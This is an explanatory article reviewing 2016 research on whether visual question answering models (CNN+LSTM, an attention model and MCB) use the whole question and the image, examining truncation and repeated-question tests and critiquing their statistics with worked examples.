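# Do visual question answering models read the whole question and look at the image? Partial-question answers and unchanging answers

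## How visual question answering worked in 2016, and why researchers doubted it

In visual question answering (VQA), a computer system answers a question, asked in ordinary language, about an image. If the image is a photograph of a shop and the question is "What kind of store is this?", a good answer might be "bakery". The task combines computer vision and language processing, and one early motive was to help people with impaired sight find out what is in front of them. The first VQA dataset came out in 2014. Two years later, there were already enough datasets and algorithms for Kafle and Kanan (2016) to review them in *Visual Question Answering*, which also covered the datasets' limits for training and testing.

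By 2016, most systems scored around 60 to 70% on the standard benchmark, against 83% for people. Accuracy alone didn't show how they reached those scores, because a system can answer some questions correctly by examining the image and others by knowing what people usually answer to questions of that sort. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) tried to separate the two in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*. They reported that leading models often settled on an answer after half the question, often gave a question the same answer across many images, and tended to fail on inputs unlike their training data.

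### The dataset and its scoring rule

*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the benchmark, a dataset also called VQA and later known as VQA 1.0. Later papers mostly cite the paper as Antol et al., after the first author of the conference version. The dataset contains 204,721 photographs from Microsoft COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects in them, plus 50,000 clip-art scenes. Paid online workers wrote three questions for each image, about 0.76 million in all. Their instructions were to write questions that would stump a smart robot that could already recognise objects, places and facial expressions, but that any person looking at the scene could answer. The questions were also supposed to need the image.

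Ten other workers then answered each question with the image in view, and three more answered it without the image. That makes thirteen answers per question and roughly 10 million in total. Most answers are very short, and 89% of those for the photographs are a single word. About 38% of the questions about photographs are yes/no questions, and 59% of the answers to those are "yes". Another 12% ask for a number, and 26% of the answers to those are "2".

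An answer's score depends on how many of the ten annotators who saw the image gave the same answer:

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave that answer ÷ 3, 1)

Under this formula, an answer that matches three annotators earns full credit, one that matches two earns two thirds, and one that matches only one earns a third. The official scoring software is slightly stricter. According to VQA's *Results Format Overview*, it averages the formula over every set of nine of the ten annotators, to keep machine scores consistent with human ones.

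*The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (Jolly, Pezzelle and colleagues, 2018) includes a question about how the vegetables in a picture are being cut. Four annotators wrote "diced", two "cubed", two "squares" and one "with knife". If a model answers "cubed", its score is averaged over the ten groups of nine formed by leaving out one annotator at a time. Eight groups contain both "cubed" answers and score 2/3 each; the other two contain only one and score 1/3 each. The average is (8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) ÷ 10, or 60%. By the same arithmetic, one match scores 30%, three score 90%, and four or more score 100%, so "diced" gets full marks.

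The software standardizes capitalization, articles, punctuation and number words before comparing answers, but it gives no credit for synonyms. It can also give full credit to two contradictory answers. In another example from Jolly and colleagues, "yes" scores 100% although more annotators chose "no". So when annotators disagree, guessing a popular answer often scores well.

### Three models

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh examined three VQA models, each trained on the training portion of the dataset and scored on the validation portion. Each model has a fixed list of frequent answers from the training data. It computes a probability for every answer on the list and outputs the most probable one, so it cannot give an answer that isn't on the list.

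The simplest model, CNN+LSTM, is the best one from the dataset paper. It uses VGGNet, a convolutional neural network (CNN) that others had trained to classify photographs, to reduce the whole image to a vector of 4,096 numbers. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) processes the question one word at a time from left to right, updating an internal state whose final value becomes the question vector. Further layers convert each vector to 1,024 numbers. The model then multiplies the two vectors element by element and passes the product to a classifier over 1,000 answers, which cover about 83% of the answers that annotators gave. The model scored 54.13% on the validation set.

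Because a single vector is a crude summary of a whole photograph, the second model keeps a separate vector for each location in the image. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2016) introduced this model, called ATT here, in *Hierarchical Question-Image Co-Attention for Visual Question Answering*. It uses "attention", which means that it computes a weight aₙ for each location n, with the weights summing to one, and represents the image by the weighted sum Σ aₙvₙ of the location vectors. ATT also computes such weights for the words of the question. In the version whose published validation score matches that of the model tested in 2016, ATT uses a first summary of the question to compute the weights on the image, then uses the weighted image to compute the weights on the question.

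ATT does this at three levels: single words, phrases of up to three words, and the whole question as encoded by an LSTM. At each level it adds the image vector to the question vector. A small network merges the three sums, starting from the word level, and chooses among 1,000 answers. ATT scored 57.02%. Lu and colleagues also tested parts of their model on the validation set, where a CNN+LSTM baseline scored 54.3%, a version with attention only to the image scored 55.9%, and the full model scored 57.0%. One of their arguments for weighting words is that the first three words of "how many horses are in this image?" carry nearly all the meaning. A model that ignores the rest of that question therefore isn't making a mistake.

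The third model won the VQA Challenge 2016, the first of the benchmark's annual competitions. *Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling for Visual Question Answering and Visual Grounding* (Fukui, Park and colleagues, 2016) focuses on how to combine the image and question vectors. Multiplying them element by element pairs each image number with only one question number. The outer product pairs every image number with every question number, which is more expressive but far too large. With two vectors of 2,048 numbers and 3,000 possible answers, the classifier would need 12.5 billion weights.

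Multimodal compact bilinear pooling (MCB) approximates the outer product cheaply. It scatters the entries of each vector at random, with random signs, over 16,000 slots, and then convolves the two scattered vectors, x′ for the image and q′ for the question. A Fourier transform (FFT) makes the convolution fast, because there it becomes an ordinary element-by-element product:

Φ = FFT⁻¹(FFT(x′) ⊙ FFT(q′))

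The output Φ is a compressed version of the full outer product. The image vectors come from a 152-layer residual network, a deeper CNN than VGGNet, and the question vector from a two-layer LSTM. The model applies MCB to the question and each image location to compute attention weights, then again to the question and the weighted image. A last layer chooses among 3,000 answers.

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh measured MCB's accuracy at 60.36% on the validation set. The seven-model ensemble built by Fukui and colleagues scored 66.5% on the test set, but its members had more training data. Fukui and colleagues also compared methods on test questions, using the same amount of training data for each. MCB scored 59.83%, little more than a point above element-by-element multiplication at 58.57%. Adding attention raised MCB's score to 62.50%.

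A present-day vision-language model (VLM) is a general language model that also accepts images. An encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, called image tokens. The language model takes these together with the question's tokens and generates the answer one token at a time, rather than choosing it from an answer list.

### Language priors and the question-only baseline

"Yellow" is a good answer to the question of what colour a banana is, even from someone who hasn't seen the picture. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues used this example to explain how well a model could do with no image, a result they had not quite expected. The effect is usually called a *language prior*, meaning the answers that the question's wording alone makes likely, given the training data. *Grounding* means that an answer depends on the part of the image that bears on the question. "Yellow" is grounded if the model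 would have answered "green" for a photograph of an unripe banana. Otherwise the answer came from the prior, though it would still be correct for most photographs.

A *question-only baseline* is a model trained and tested on the questions without the images, to measure how far language priors go. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues ran one alongside several cruder guessing strategies, and also had people answer without the image. The figures below are percentages on open-ended questions about photographs, from the 2016 edition of their paper. The machine and human scores come from different test portions of the dataset. The models had also trained on the validation questions, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the full model's 57.75% here and the 54.13% above.

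| Who or what answers | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "yes", the most common answer | 29.66 | 70.81 | 0.39 | 1.15 |
| Most common answer for each question type | 37.54 | 71.03 | 35.77 | 9.38 |
| Image-only model | 28.13 | 64.01 | 0.42 | 3.77 |
| Question-only model (two-layer LSTM) | 50.39 | 78.41 | 34.68 | 30.03 |
| Full CNN+LSTM model | 57.75 | 80.50 | 36.77 | 43.08 |
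| People, question only | 40.81 | 67.60 | 25.77 | 21.22 |
| People, question and image | 83.30 | 95.77 | 83.39 | 72.67 |

Answering "yes" to every question, including those about colours and numbers, scores almost 30%. A model that has never received an image scores just over 50%, which is 87% of the full model's score. Adding the image raises the model's score by about 7 points and people's by more than 42. The question-only model also beats people who can't see the image by nearly 10 points. Those people have only common sense to go on, whereas the model has learned which answers appear often in the dataset.

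If the full model had been working out its answers from the image, removing the image should have lowered its accuracy sharply, as it did for people. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh took the small drop as evidence that VQA models relied heavily on the question and perhaps did not really understand the image. They had another reason to look closer, because only 5 points separated the top nine entries in the 2016 challenge, so accuracy scores were little help in telling how the designs differed.

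But the gap varies with the type of question. The image adds about 2 points for yes/no and number questions, and 13 for all others. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues found even larger differences when they broke down the accuracy of a simpler model, which ignores most word order, by the opening words of the question. With the image, its accuracy rises from 38% to 81% on questions beginning "what sport" and from 23% to 60% on "what animal", but falls from 70.8% to 69.9% on "is the" and from 43.8% to 40.3% on "how many". On these numbers, the models did use images for questions that a glance at the scene can answer, but the images didn't help them count.

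The "how many" figures also show why an accuracy gap is weak evidence about grounding. If accuracy falls when the image is added, some answers must have changed, so the image may well have influenced the model, though unhelpfully. Part of the difference could also be noise, because the two scores come from separately trained networks. A small gap could therefore mean that the model ignores the image, or that it relies on the image but recognises things badly.

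A more direct check is to change the inputs to a single trained model. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh did this with CNN+LSTM and ATT. They gave each model the real question with an averaged image vector, then the real image with an averaged question vector. Supplying the real question changed about 40% more of the responses than supplying the real image did. That fits the suspicion that the answer depends mainly on the question, although averaged vectors are unusual inputs that neither model was trained on. The researchers' main tests used real questions and real images, and counted how often the answer stayed the same when one of the two changed.

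## Answering after half the question: the truncation test of 2016

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh used a *truncation test* to find out whether VQA models used the whole question. They gave each model only the first part of a question and checked whether its answer matched the one it gave to the full question. They ran the test on CNN+LSTM, ATT and MCB with validation questions, keeping the image the same while increasing the share of the question's words shown, counted from the left, from 0% to 100%.

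They recorded two percentages at each length. Agreement is the share of questions for which the model gives the same answer to the fragment as to the full question. Accuracy is the usual VQA score of the answers to the fragments. Giving the same wrong answer to both the fragment and the full question raises a model's agreement but not its accuracy.

The test is easiest to understand with CNN+LSTM, which updates its internal state after every word. When a question is cut short, the classifier receives the state after the last remaining word. It must still choose one of its 1,000 answers, even if the only word is "Is".

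### Results at the halfway point

The table gives the results when the models received half of each question. The last column is arithmetic on the two columns before it.

| Model | Same answer as for the full question | Full-question accuracy | Share of that accuracy kept | Half-question accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 40% | 54.13% | 68% | about 37% |
| ATT | 49% | 57.02% | 74% | about 42% |
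| MCB | 45% | 60.36% | 67% | about 40% |

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh summed up the agreement figures as models often "jump[ing] to conclusions". But the same figures show that the second half of the question changed the answer more than half the time for all three models (60% for CNN+LSTM, 51% for ATT and 55% for MCB).

They also concluded that CNN+LSTM relies more on the first few words of a question than on the later ones, but the accuracy figures don't support this very well. Given the image, CNN+LSTM scored 24% with no words, about 37% with the first half of the question, and 54% with the whole question. The first half therefore added about 13 points and the second half about 17. The later words may only be useful in combination with the earlier ones, so these gains don't measure the two halves separately. Still, a model that mostly ignored the ends of questions should not gain more from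 the second half than from the first.

The starting point of 24% probably understates what the image can contribute. The image-only model and always answering "yes" both scored higher on the test questions. CNN+LSTM had trained only on complete questions, so an empty one was unlike its training data. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018) found in *Did the Model Understand the Question?* that a different VQA network kept 44.3% of its accuracy with empty questions, nearly the same proportion as CNN+LSTM.

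CNN+LSTM's score of 37% at the halfway point is also close to the 37.5% that Agrawal, Lu and colleagues scored by giving the most common answer for each question type. The two scores come from different portions of the dataset, so the comparison is only rough, but it suggests that CNN+LSTM got little more from half a question than the question's type.

### What happened word by word

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh printed the CNN+LSTM model's answer after each word of several questions. One was "Is there a tram to the west of where the people are?" The answer was "outside" after "Is" and "beach" after "Is there". It changed to "yes" at the third word, "a", before the question had mentioned a tram, and stayed "yes" for the remaining nine words.

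Although the reference answer is "no", this example is a poor illustration of an error, because the printed score for "yes" is 100%. Under the official scoring rule, that score requires at least four of the ten annotators to have written "yes". They may have disagreed about which way was west, since a photograph rarely shows this. The example still illustrates an early answer well.

Another question was "How many different directions are the benches facing?" The model answered "yes" after "How" and "2" after "How many", and kept answering "2" for the remaining six words. The reference answer is "3", but "2" scored 90%, so three annotators must have given it. When the model first answered "2", the question hadn't yet specified what to count, but "2" was a sensible guess because it is the most common answer to number questions.

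The last six words may have affected the model even though its answer stayed the same, because the test records only the most probable answer. The probability of "2" might have risen from 30% after "How many" to 90% after "benches", or it might have fallen while remaining higher than that of any other answer.

In a third example, the early answer seems reasonable. For "What type of surface is the man standing on?", the model answered "umbrellas", "shadow" and "kite" after the first three words. After the fourth word, "surface", it answered "grass", which was correct and didn't change again. A person looking at the photograph could probably also have answered correctly at that word.

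The answers to "Where is the light fixture in the photo?" changed much more:

| Words given to the model | Answer |
|---|---|
| Where | bathroom |
| Where is | outside |
| Where is the | bathroom |
| Where is the light | counter |
| Where is the light fixture | on left |
| Where is the light fixture in | window |
| The full question | window |

The reference answer is "bathroom", and "window" scored zero. So the model gave the right answer after one word and again after three, then switched to a wrong one as the question became more specific.

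This example also shows that a match between the halfway answer and the final answer does not prove that the answer had settled by halfway. To have settled by then, it must match the final answer at every length from that point on. An answer can match at halfway, change two words later and change back by the end, much as "bathroom" changed to "outside" and back.

If a model's answer has settled by halfway, it matches the model's answer to the full question, but a matching answer may still change at some length in between and then change back. The 40% for CNN+LSTM is therefore an upper limit on the share of questions for which its answer had settled by halfway. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh made the stronger claim that these answers had "converged". To establish it, they would have needed to report how often the answer stayed the same at all later lengths.

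### Differences between types of question

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh also compared CNN+LSTM and ATT on yes/no, number and other questions. On yes/no questions, ATT's answers converged after the first few words, and its accuracy was already as high as with the full question. CNN+LSTM's answers converged only after at least 35% of the question, when it also reached the accuracy it had with the full question. The two models behaved similarly on number and other questions.

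This strongly affects the overall results because 38.4% of the questions are yes/no questions, and models score far higher on them than on the rest. *From Image to Language* (2023), a review of VQA methods, lists ATT's accuracy on yes/no test questions as 79.7%. If ATT did about as well on the validation questions, yes/no questions contributed 0.384 × 79.7, or roughly 31 points, to its overall accuracy. They would have contributed the same amount at the halfway point, since ATT had already reached its full yes/no accuracy.

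ATT's overall accuracy after half the question was about 42%, which leaves only 11 or 12 percentage points for questions that aren't yes/no. Those questions make up 62% of the dataset, so ATT must have answered about 19% of them correctly. The same calculation gives about 43% with the full question. CNN+LSTM's accuracy on yes/no test questions is 80.5%, so its estimated accuracy on the other questions is about 10% after half the question and 38% with the full question.

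These estimates mix results from different portions of the dataset, and the models had more training data for the test scores. But the conclusion doesn't depend on exact figures. If the true yes/no accuracy were five points lower, the estimates for the other questions would rise by only about three points. Both models apparently lost more than half their accuracy on those other questions when they received only half the words. Most of their remaining overall accuracy came from yes/no questions.

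Agrawal, Lu and colleagues reported that a simple question-only model scored 86.5% on questions beginning "is there", and that adding the image made practically no difference. People usually ask whether something is there when they can see it, so "yes" is a good guess from those two words alone. If the rest of the question and the image seldom improve on that guess, training does little to teach a model to change it.

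### Dropping words by part of speech

Truncation always removes the end of a question, so it can't show whether a word affects the answer because of its position or its part of speech. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh therefore ran a second test. They removed all words of one part of speech, wherever they appeared, and counted how often the answer stayed the same.

Across all questions, removing wh-words such as "what" and "where" changed the most answers, and removing pronouns changed the fewest. The pattern was different within each type of question:

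| Type of question | Most influential words, CNN+LSTM | Most influential words, ATT |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Adjectives | Adjectives |
| Number | Adjectives | Wh-words |
| Other | Nouns | Nouns |

The researchers suggested that adjectives matter for yes/no questions because many of these are about an attribute, as in "Is the cup empty?", which is incomplete without its adjective. But the adjective is also the last word, so this result seems to conflict with the finding that the first few words of a yes/no question are enough. The two findings could both be true if removing an adjective changes more answers than removing other kinds of words, but still only a minority.

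The result for number questions may partly depend on how words are labeled. Software that labels parts of speech normally treats "many" as an adjective, so removing the adjectives from "How many zebras are there?" would leave "How zebras are there?", which no longer clearly asks for a number. CNN+LSTM's sensitivity to adjectives could therefore be sensitivity to the phrase that identifies the question type.

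Nouns had the most influence on the answers to the remaining questions, which make up about half the dataset. In a question such as "What is the man holding?", the noun comes after the opening words, so the models evidently used more than those words. This fits the sharp loss of accuracy that the calculation above suggests.

### Why an answer might stay the same

If a model gives the same answer to half a question as to the whole question, it may not have used the second half, but several other explanations are possible.

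English questions usually begin with the words that set their type. "How many" calls for a number, "what color" for a colour and "is there" for a yes or a no. Most questions in the dataset have between four and ten words, so the first half, two to five words, often contains the whole phrase that sets the type. Mudrakarta and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the 2016 results. Several of the words that most influenced the answers in the network they studied tend to come at the start of a question, although "color" often comes in the middle.

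The same thing happens without images. For *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020), Sen and Saffari trained the language model BERT on five datasets of questions about written passages, then tested it with only the first half of each question. They measured F1, which gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the reference answer. On four of the datasets, BERT kept between 73% and 84% of the score it got with full questions. The VQA models had kept between 67% and 74% of their accuracy, so the effect isn't limited to image questions or to the networks of 2016.

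Sen and Saffari also tried a simple rule that uses only the first word of the question. It answers "who" with the first person named in the passage, "when" with the first date, and "where" with the first place. On four of the five datasets, the rule achieved more than 40% of BERT's score. The first word narrows the possible answers enough that a rule can do fairly well without understanding the question.

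Sometimes the first half of a question contains everything the model needs. After "How many zebras", the words "are there" add almost nothing, and a model that already has the right number shouldn't change it. The 2016 test counts this unchanged answer the same way as the one in the tram example, where the model settled on an answer before the question's subject appeared.

Two answers can also agree by chance, and they do so much more often on yes/no questions. Imagine a model whose answer to half a question has no connection with its answer to the full question, except that it draws both from the usual answers to that type. If 60% of its answers to yes/no questions are "yes" and 40% are "no", the probability that the two agree is:

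0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Now take an open question with ten equally common answers, such as ten colours. The probability of agreement is:

10 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.10

If a test found 60% agreement on both kinds of question, the result would be only 8 points above chance for yes/no questions but 50 points above it for open questions. If 38% of a dataset's questions were yes/no and 62% were open, this imaginary model would show 26% agreement overall by chance, since its two answers are unrelated. A model that answered "yes" more often would show more. These numbers aren't estimates for CNN+LSTM, ATT or MCB, whose answers had other proportions, but they show that 40% agreement shouldn't be compared with zero.

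Another difficulty is that the models had never trained on unfinished questions. "Outside" is not a sensible answer to "Is", nor is "umbrellas" to "What". Systems built for quiz bowl face the same problem, because players in that competition can answer before the question is finished. *Studio Ousia's Quiz Bowl Question Answering System* (2018) describes a model that receives a question one word at a time and must answer incomplete questions accurately. It was trained on questions that were each cut off at a random point. With the same training, the 2016 models might have given better answers at the halfway point, and perhaps those answers would have matched their final ones more often.

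A model can even score higher with less of the question, because the input is unfamiliar. On SQuAD 2.0, one of the datasets that Sen and Saffari used, BERT scored 75.6 with full questions, 36.4 with the first half, 22.8 with the first word and 49.5 with no question at all. The dataset includes questions with no answer in the passage, and BERT did better on those when it received no words. An empty question can't be more informative than half a question, so part of the score must depend on how the model responds to unfamiliar input and whether that response counts as correct in the dataset.

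The 2016 test also has no human comparison. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues had asked people to answer full questions without the image, but a comparison for the truncation test would require showing people the image and only the first half of the question. They would have to guess, and some of their guesses would match their answers to the full question. If 40% matched, the figure for CNN+LSTM would be unremarkable, but it would be more worrying if only 15% did.

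Agrawal, Batra and Parikh wrote that this behaviour was in some sense "correct" given the models and the training data, because the models are trained to capture the statistics of the dataset. They said they used human-sounding descriptions only to make the findings easier to explain. On this view, "2" is the right response to "How many", and it becomes a problem only if the model keeps that answer when the image and the rest of the question call for another.

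The truncation test can't identify those cases, because it never compares two full questions that need different answers. The tram question could be paired with "Is there a tram to the east of where the people are?" Both begin with the same six words, which are half of each question. If a photograph shows one tram, clearly to the west of the people, the correct answers are "yes" and "no". A model that answers "yes" to both has failed to use the second half properly, although it may have failed to locate the tram or the people rather than to process the words. From 2018 onwards, researchers ran tests closer to this one, deleting or replacing particular words in the question.

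## Giving one answer to many images: the repeated-question test of 2016

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh also ran the reverse of the truncation test, keeping the question the same and changing the image. They could do this because some questions, such as "What color is the sky?", are so ordinary that annotators wrote them word for word about many photographs. If a model's answers depend on the image, they should change when the correct answer differs from one photograph to the next.

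Agrawal, Batra and Parikh used the 263 questions that each appear with at least 25 images in the validation set. For each question, they computed the *same-answer rate*, the share of images for which the model gives its most common answer. If a model answers "2" to "How many zebras?" for 15 of 30 images, its rate for that question is 50%. They plotted the rates as a histogram, with a cumulative curve showing the percentage of questions at or above each rate.

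The table shows their results. The question counts are arithmetic on the percentages.

| Model | Questions with a rate of at least 50% | Count, out of 263 | Accuracy on questions with a rate of 50–55% | Accuracy on the whole validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN+LSTM | 56% | about 147 | 56% | 54.13% |
| ATT | 42% | about 110 | 60% | 57.02% |
| MCB | 40% | about 105 | 73% | 60.36% |

The researchers called the 56% for CNN+LSTM "fairly high" and thought it suggested that the model was picking the same answer regardless of the image. That conclusion is too strong, because only a rate of 100% would mean that the answer never changed. A model with a rate of 50% can still give other answers for half the images.

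The same figures are also evidence that the models used the image. A question-only model receives the same input each time a question is repeated, so it always gives the same answer and has a rate of 100% for all 263 questions. CNN+LSTM's rate was below 50% for 44% of the questions. Only the image differed between uses of a question, so the image must have changed those answers.

ATT and MCB repeated answers across images less often, which the researchers found promising because both models use attention, giving weights to particular regions of the image. But attention may not be the only reason for the improvement, because the test included only one model without it, and MCB also has a deeper CNN and a different way of combining the image with the question. The difference between ATT and MCB is about five questions, which is too few to mean much.

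The sample is also unusual because its 263 questions are all common ones. A question as specific as "Which vehicle is towing a small trailer?" is unlikely to be in the test, since few people would ask it about 25 different images. The training data probably included many of the 263 questions, paired with a familiar answer. Each question counts once, whether it appears with 25 images or several hundred, so 56% is a share of questions, not of answers.

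### Whether repeating an answer pays

Each model was more accurate on questions with a rate between 50% and 55% than it was overall. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh concluded that giving the same response across images "seems to be statistically favorable". This may well be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it.

The band is very narrow. For a question with 25 images, the most common answer must cover exactly 13 to fall inside it, since 12 is 48% and 14 is 56%. The accuracy figure also includes the other 12 images, which received different answers, so it doesn't measure how often the repeated answer was right.

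There may also be few questions in the band. If the questions above 50% were spread evenly between 50% and 100%, each five-point band would contain about 15 questions for CNN+LSTM and 10 or 11 for the other two models. If accuracy typically varied by 25 points from one question to another, the average for a band would have a standard error of about 6 to 8 points. The advantages of 2 points for CNN+LSTM and 3 points for ATT would be well within that error, but MCB's 13 points would be harder to attribute to chance.

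Even a reliable difference could have another cause. The comparison is with the whole validation set, and stock questions may be easier than the rest. A fairer test would compare repeated questions that have high rates with repeated questions of the same type that have low rates.

An earlier version of the paper, which covered only CNN+LSTM and ATT, gave the same 56% and 60% as the accuracy on all questions with a rate of at least half. The published version gives them as the accuracy for the narrow band. If the published wording is right, these figures don't cover the questions that matter most here, those for which a model gave nearly every image the same answer.

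In one of the printed examples, CNN+LSTM answered "snow" to "What covers the ground?" for every image and was always correct. The wording reveals the answer because the annotators wrote their questions while looking at the photographs. An ordinary lawn didn't prompt them to ask what covers the ground, so they asked only when it was covered in snow.

We can't tell from those images whether the model recognised the snow, because a model that did and a model that never used the image would both have a same-answer rate of 100%. Telling them apart would require asking the same question about a photograph of a floor covered in leaves, which the dataset doesn't provide. In other examples from the paper, CNN+LSTM also gave one answer to all the images but was wrong about several of them.

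Manjunatha, Saini and Davis (2018), in *Explicit Bias Discovery in Visual Question Answering Models*, looked for similar habits in a later attention model, trained on the second version of the VQA dataset. For over 200,000 validation questions, they recorded the words of the question, the kind of image patch that received the most attention, and the model's answer. They used a standard algorithm to find combinations of these that occurred unusually often. One resulting rule linked the question words "why" and "blurry" to the answer "movement". The rule included no type of image patch, so they suggested that the model had memorised the answer and would give it even for an irrelevant image.

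They didn't report trying this with irrelevant images, and the rule is weaker than it sounds. Its confidence is 0.46, so the model answered "movement" to 46% of the questions containing those two words. The rule rests on only about a dozen answers. Some of the model's other answers to these questions may have been synonyms such as "motion", but some may have depended on the photograph.

Other rules do include the image. For questions with the words "what", "time" and "day", the same model tended to answer "afternoon" when the attended patch showed a bright sky and "night" when it showed a dark one. This is still a learned association, but the answer depends on the image. A same-answer rate for "What time of day is it?" would depend heavily on how many of the photographs showed daylight.

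### Why yes/no questions always reach the halfway mark

The 50% threshold has a more basic problem. If a model answers a question only with "yes" or "no", it must give one of those answers for at least half the images. With 25 images, the most even split possible is 13 to 12 (52%). Even a perfect model would therefore give the same answer for at least half the images on every yes/no question in the test.

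This problem depends on the rate being the share of images that receive the most common answer, and two of the paper's captions show that it is. The histogram's caption refers to the same answer for at least a certain percentage of images, and the caption to a set of examples in the appendix refers to a single answer that is the same for at least half of them. The text is less clear. It describes the rate as the percentage of the time that the response "does not change across images", which could also mean comparing the images two at a time. A 13–12 split would then give 144 matching pairs out of 300, or 48%, which is below the threshold.

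It also affects the accuracy band. If a model answers a question only "yes" or "no", it must give its more common answer for at least half of the images. The yes/no questions in the 50–55% band are therefore the ones on which the model varied its answers most, so they provide little evidence that repeating an answer improves accuracy.

The appendix has separate histograms for yes/no, number and other questions. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh reported that ATT was more repetitive than CNN+LSTM on yes/no questions and less repetitive on number questions. If both models answer yes/no questions only with "yes" or "no", each must give the same answer for at least half of a question's images, so they can differ only in how far they exceed 50%. For example, ATT might answer "yes" for 90% of a question's images and CNN+LSTM for 70%.

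This fits the truncation results, in which ATT settled on its answers to yes/no questions after the first few words. The extra repetition didn't lower ATT's accuracy much, since the two models score within a point of each other on yes/no test questions. It also didn't affect the main figure of 42%, in which a rate of 52% counts the same as a rate of 100%.

Because yes/no questions cross the threshold automatically, the headline figures can be corrected for them. If a fraction p of the 263 questions are yes/no questions, and a fraction h of all the questions reach the halfway mark, then the share of the remaining questions that reach it is:

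(h − p) ÷ (1 − p)

The value of p can't be more than about 40%, because only 40% of the questions reached the mark for MCB. The table gives the corrected share for three possible values of p, the last of which is the proportion of yes/no questions in the whole dataset.

| Yes/no share of the 263 questions | CNN+LSTM | ATT | MCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56% | 42% | 40% |
| 20% | 45% | 28% | 25% |
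| 38% | 29% | 6% | 3% |

If the repeated questions had the same mix of types as the whole dataset, ATT and MCB would have given the same answer for half the images on very few of the "number" and "other" questions, while CNN+LSTM would have done so on more than a quarter of them. The test would then be good evidence that CNN+LSTM repeated its answers across images, but almost no evidence that ATT and MCB did.

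The correction assumes that the models always answer yes/no questions with "yes" or "no". All three could give another answer, since they choose from a list of at least 1,000, but their training makes this unlikely. If the assumption holds, the whole 14-point gap between CNN+LSTM and ATT comes from "number" and "other" questions, where ATT's answers varied more. The case for ATT on these questions is therefore stronger than it appears from the raw percentages.

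### A worked example with 25 images

Removing the yes/no questions wouldn't be enough, because a perfect model can also cross the threshold on an open question. Suppose "What sport is this?" appears with 25 images, and the correct answer is "tennis" for 13, "baseball" for 6, "skiing" for 4 and "soccer" for 2. A perfect model would therefore have a same-answer rate of 13/25, or 52%.

An obvious improvement is to subtract the rate among the correct answers from the model's rate. A model that answers "tennis" for 23 of the images has a rate of 92%, which is 40 points too high. But this comparison can miss a model that ignores the image completely. If a model assigned 13 "tennis", 6 "baseball", 4 "skiing" and 2 "soccer" answers to the images at random, the difference would be zero.

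A better way is to compare images in pairs. The 25 images make 300 pairs, and the two images have different correct answers in 200 of them. A model should never give the same answer to both images in any of those 200 pairs. The table compares four imaginary models, and the figures for the random model are averages.

| Model | Same-answer rate | Accuracy | Pairs wrongly given one answer, out of 200 |
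|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 52% | 100% | 0 |
| "Baseball" for two of the baseball images, "tennis" for the rest | 92% | 60% | 162 |
| "Tennis" for every image | 100% | 52% | 200 |
| Correct proportions, assigned at random | 52% | 36% | about 67 |

The last column isolates insensitivity to the image, because it counts only cases in which the answer should have changed. It has to be read together with accuracy, because the random model changes its answer more often than the second model, but its changes are unrelated to the content of the photographs. Counting the pairs in which both answers are correct would reveal this.

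Agrawal, Batra and Parikh could have made such a comparison, since the dataset includes the annotators' answers for every image. For each of the 263 questions, they could have taken the annotators' most common answer for each image as correct and counted only the pairs of images for which that answer differed. This would have excluded questions like "What covers the ground?", which have no such pairs.

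Even then, a model may give the same answer for two images because it processes both but can't tell them apart. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues found that the best model in the dataset paper did well when the correct answer was something like "tennis", "bathroom" or "wii" (the games console), less well on 1, 2 and 3, and very badly on counts such as 5, 8 and 10. A model that answers "2" for both a photograph of five zebras and a photograph of eight may be unable to count them and be giving its best guess.

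Two ordinary photographs also differ in many ways besides the one that matters. A tighter comparison uses *balanced pairs*, which are similar images with different correct answers to the same question, or edits a single image. *Towards Causal VQA* (2019) tested several models, including a CNN+LSTM, on edited images. For some questions, it removed an object irrelevant to the answer, so the model's answer should have stayed the same. For counting questions, it edited the image so that the correct answer fell by one. A model that always answers "2" would pass the first check but fail the second.

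Answers that do change raise a similar difficulty, because a low same-answer rate is evidence that the image affects the answer, but not that the answer is grounded. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (2018) describes a model with the same kind of image and question attention as ATT. When a question was about grass and the picture contained none, the model tended to answer with one of the dominant colours in the image. Its answers to that question could vary a great deal from image to image, giving it a low same-answer rate, even though none of them could depend on grass that wasn't there.

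### Changing the question compared with changing the image

In the test with averaged vectors, described earlier, supplying the real question changed about 40% more of the responses than supplying the real image. That might mean 40 percentage points more or 1.4 times as many. If the image changed 50% of the responses, the question would have changed 90% on the first reading and 70% on the second.

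The second reading would be unremarkable. A hypothetical system that is always right when it has both inputs might guess as well as the question-only model of 2015 when the image is missing (about 50% right) and as well as the image-only model when the question is missing (about 28% right). Supplying the missing image would then correct the other 50% of its answers, and supplying the missing question would correct the other 72%. The question would change roughly 45% more of the responses than the image, even though the system uses both perfectly.

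This calculation is rough, because VQA scores include partial credit and averaged vectors may produce different guesses from those of separately trained models. On the first reading, a gap of 40 points would be well above the 22 points in this example and would suggest that the models relied too much on the question. But some gap is natural, because the question indicates whether to name a colour, count something or say "yes", and the image alone does not.

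### Why training leads to unchanging answers

Agrawal, Batra and Parikh called these behaviours "somewhat pathological" but also in some sense "correct", because maximum-likelihood training adjusts a model to give the highest possible probability to the annotators' answers.

A model can fit the data very well and still never change its answer. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes" for 60% of the images and "no" for 40%, and the model can't extract anything useful from the images. Maximum-likelihood training will lead it to give "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" a probability of 40%, which matches the data exactly. But the model outputs only the more probable answer, so it answers "yes" every time and is right for 60% of the images. Choosing answers at random with those probabilities would make it right for only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

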